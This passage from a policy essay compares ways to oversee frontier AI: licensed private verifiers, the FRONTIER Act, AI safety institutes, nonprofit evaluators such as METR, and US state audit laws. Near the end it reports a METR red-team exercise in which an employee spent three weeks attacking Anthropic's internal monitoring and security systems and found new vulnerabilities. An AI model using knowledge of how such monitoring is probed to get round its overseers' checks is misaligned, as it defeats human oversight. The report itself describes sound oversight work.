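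4. The government keeps checking the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a company whose methods fail.

The testing companies would compete on price and efficiency. In theory, they could not compete by being lenient, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract engineers and investors who would invent better tests. They doubt that public employees would, because this kind of innovation is "just not what the public sector is good at". The British institute's widely used Inspect software is a good counterexample.

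Inspectors may try to please the companies that pay them. Hadfield and Clark point to two precedents, the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak official oversight of Boeing before its 737 MAX crashes. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which it links to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of a regulatory market, raises the further risk that AI companies could buy the start-ups that oversee them.

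Frontier AI is a particularly difficult case for private regulation because it has so few developers. Hadfield and Clark argue that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand companies. But if only seven companies build frontier models, a government would save little by supervising four private regulators instead. Each regulator would have about two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income.

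### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would create this kind of market. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" if, over three years, the developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff. It would also review models that the company uses only internally, which worry the British institute's directors.

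The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, and the company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. If a model the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, the department would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults.

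The sponsors' June draft would have made the American institute responsible for licensing. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary for AI security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but still wants Congress to invest heavily in the institute, so that the government and the verifiers have trusted methods of measurement. He also found a loophole in the bill's strictest checks, which apply only to companies with both high spending and high revenue, so a company that spent far more than $10 billion but had not yet sold much would escape them.

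Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for licensed verifiers, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) objects that oversight starts too late unless companies keep records as events happen. Some in the industry think the plan already goes too far. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

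### How the options compare

The entries for licensed verifiers describe what the FRONTIER Act would do, since there is no record to judge them by.

| | Dedicated institute | Security agencies | Nonprofit evaluators | Licensed verifiers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets they can see | Some state secrets; what companies agree to share | Most state secrets; what companies agree to share | What companies agree to share | Company records, by law | Everything about their own models; few state secrets |
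| Speed | Fast for a government body | Fast where staff and facilities exist | Fast once a company agrees | Slow to set up, then probably fast | Fastest |
| Pay | Well below companies' | Well below companies' | Higher, if donors are generous | Market rates | Highest |
| Independence | No commercial stake, but ministers can interfere | No commercial stake, but ministers can interfere | Good, though companies control access | Doubtful, since clients pay | None |
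| Public accountability | Through ministers and parliament | Weak, because most work is secret | Published reports, but no duty to voters | Through licences and redacted reports | Only what they publish or the law requires |
| After a change of government | Ministers can rename, redirect or silence it | Main mission usually survives | Little direct effect | New officials can relax the licensing rules | Little direct effect |

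No option does well on every measure. Nonprofits are the least exposed to elections, but a company can end their access without giving a reason. Licensed verifiers would have a right to that access, though only as long as politicians kept enforcing it.

### Three criticisms from 2024

Araujo and colleagues recorded criticisms that the first institutes focused too narrowly, duplicated the work of other bodies, and were too close to the AI industry.

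Some researchers complained that tests for dangerous abilities did not cover bias and unfairness well enough, while American interest groups complained that attention to safety held back innovation. Governments have since moved towards the interest groups' view, most clearly when Britain took bias out of its institute's remit. This makes the researchers' complaint stronger now than in 2024, because a recruitment tool that rejects people because of their ethnicity does harm today.

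The opposing view is that the institutes survived because their remit was narrow. Politicians who disagree about bias and free speech can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make nerve gas. This is plausible for the United States, where the institute survived under a party that associated "AI safety" with left-wing policy, although the companies' support also helped. But the narrow remit did not protect the American institute from the order to stop publishing. The argument is less convincing for Britain, whose institute was already growing before ministers narrowed its remit.

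The expected overlap with standards bodies has been small. The institutes have mostly worked on testing methods, and their network has been slow to write guidance, so they have hardly displaced the International Organization for Standardization. There is more overlap within the American government, where the NSA now leads on hacking, one of the American institute's main subjects.

The institutes' work also overlaps. Araujo and colleagues suggested that each could specialise, and that Japan, for example, might focus on governing computing power because of its role in the chip industry. Japan has instead decided to build a broad testing team like Britain's. Some of this duplication is wasteful, but it can be a useful backup. When the American institute largely stopped reporting on American frontier models in 2026, the British institute and METR were still publishing.

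Critics of the institutes' closeness to industry feared that officials who relied on companies' goodwill would be lenient, and that voluntary testing would weaken support for laws. There is little public sign of leniency, at least in Britain, where the institute has published unflattering results and its directors wrote their November letter. The fear about laws is harder to dismiss because Britain has repeatedly postponed its AI bill, though ministers also had economic and diplomatic reasons for the delay. In the United States, the clearest threat to the institute's independence has come from the White House.

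### What only a state can do

The case for keeping this expertise inside government is clearest for tests that need classified knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work or what a terrorist group is trying to make. A state can let contractors with security clearance do part of this work, as the research centres do, but it has to control who sees the material.

Other tasks need public authority. Only a government can order a company to withdraw a model or punish a dishonest verifier. Government should also decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values as well as technology. Hadfield and Clark say that leaving such choices to industry creates a "democratic deficit".

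A government can buy most of the rest, including test software, translation, studies with volunteers and attacks on a model's safeguards. Even some work on biological weapons can be done outside the state. In 2023 Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to examine whether Anthropic's models could speed up the development of such weapons. The EU AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control.

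Private testers can also protect commercial secrets. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

Britain already has an industry from which the government could buy this expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that it provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year, and the government has promised an £11 million fund for new testing technology. They suggest that the institute help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them.

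But a government that bought all its expertise would struggle to tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Hadfield and Clark accept that officials need enough technical skill to judge the private regulators, so outsourcing can reduce the number of specialists a government employs but not eliminate the need for them.

### The mixture in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that private auditors do most of the checking while governments set the rules and punish negligence, as with company accounts. The arrangements in 2026 are looser. The British institute tests models itself and helps fund METR, which advises the EU AI Office and reviews companies' risk reports.

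METR's most ambitious project so far was a pilot study in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. Government testers often lack this kind of information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

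This is a considerable change from 2024, when *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* corrected a common belief that METR routinely received models before release. It is also an exception, since *Frontier AI Auditing* found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Their assessments were usually one-off, and companies often updated a system without letting anyone check it again. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

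American states have begun to require outside checks. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company that promises little could pass easily. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would also judge whether the largest developers' standards were good enough.

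Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers in April, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme soon afterwards, according to Fathom. In January, California's Senate approved a bill that would set up a state commission to oversee AI auditors.

None of these laws has yet produced evidence about how well private verification works. The Illinois audits start in January 2028, and until then outside checks on frontier models in the United States will depend mainly on the companies' consent.
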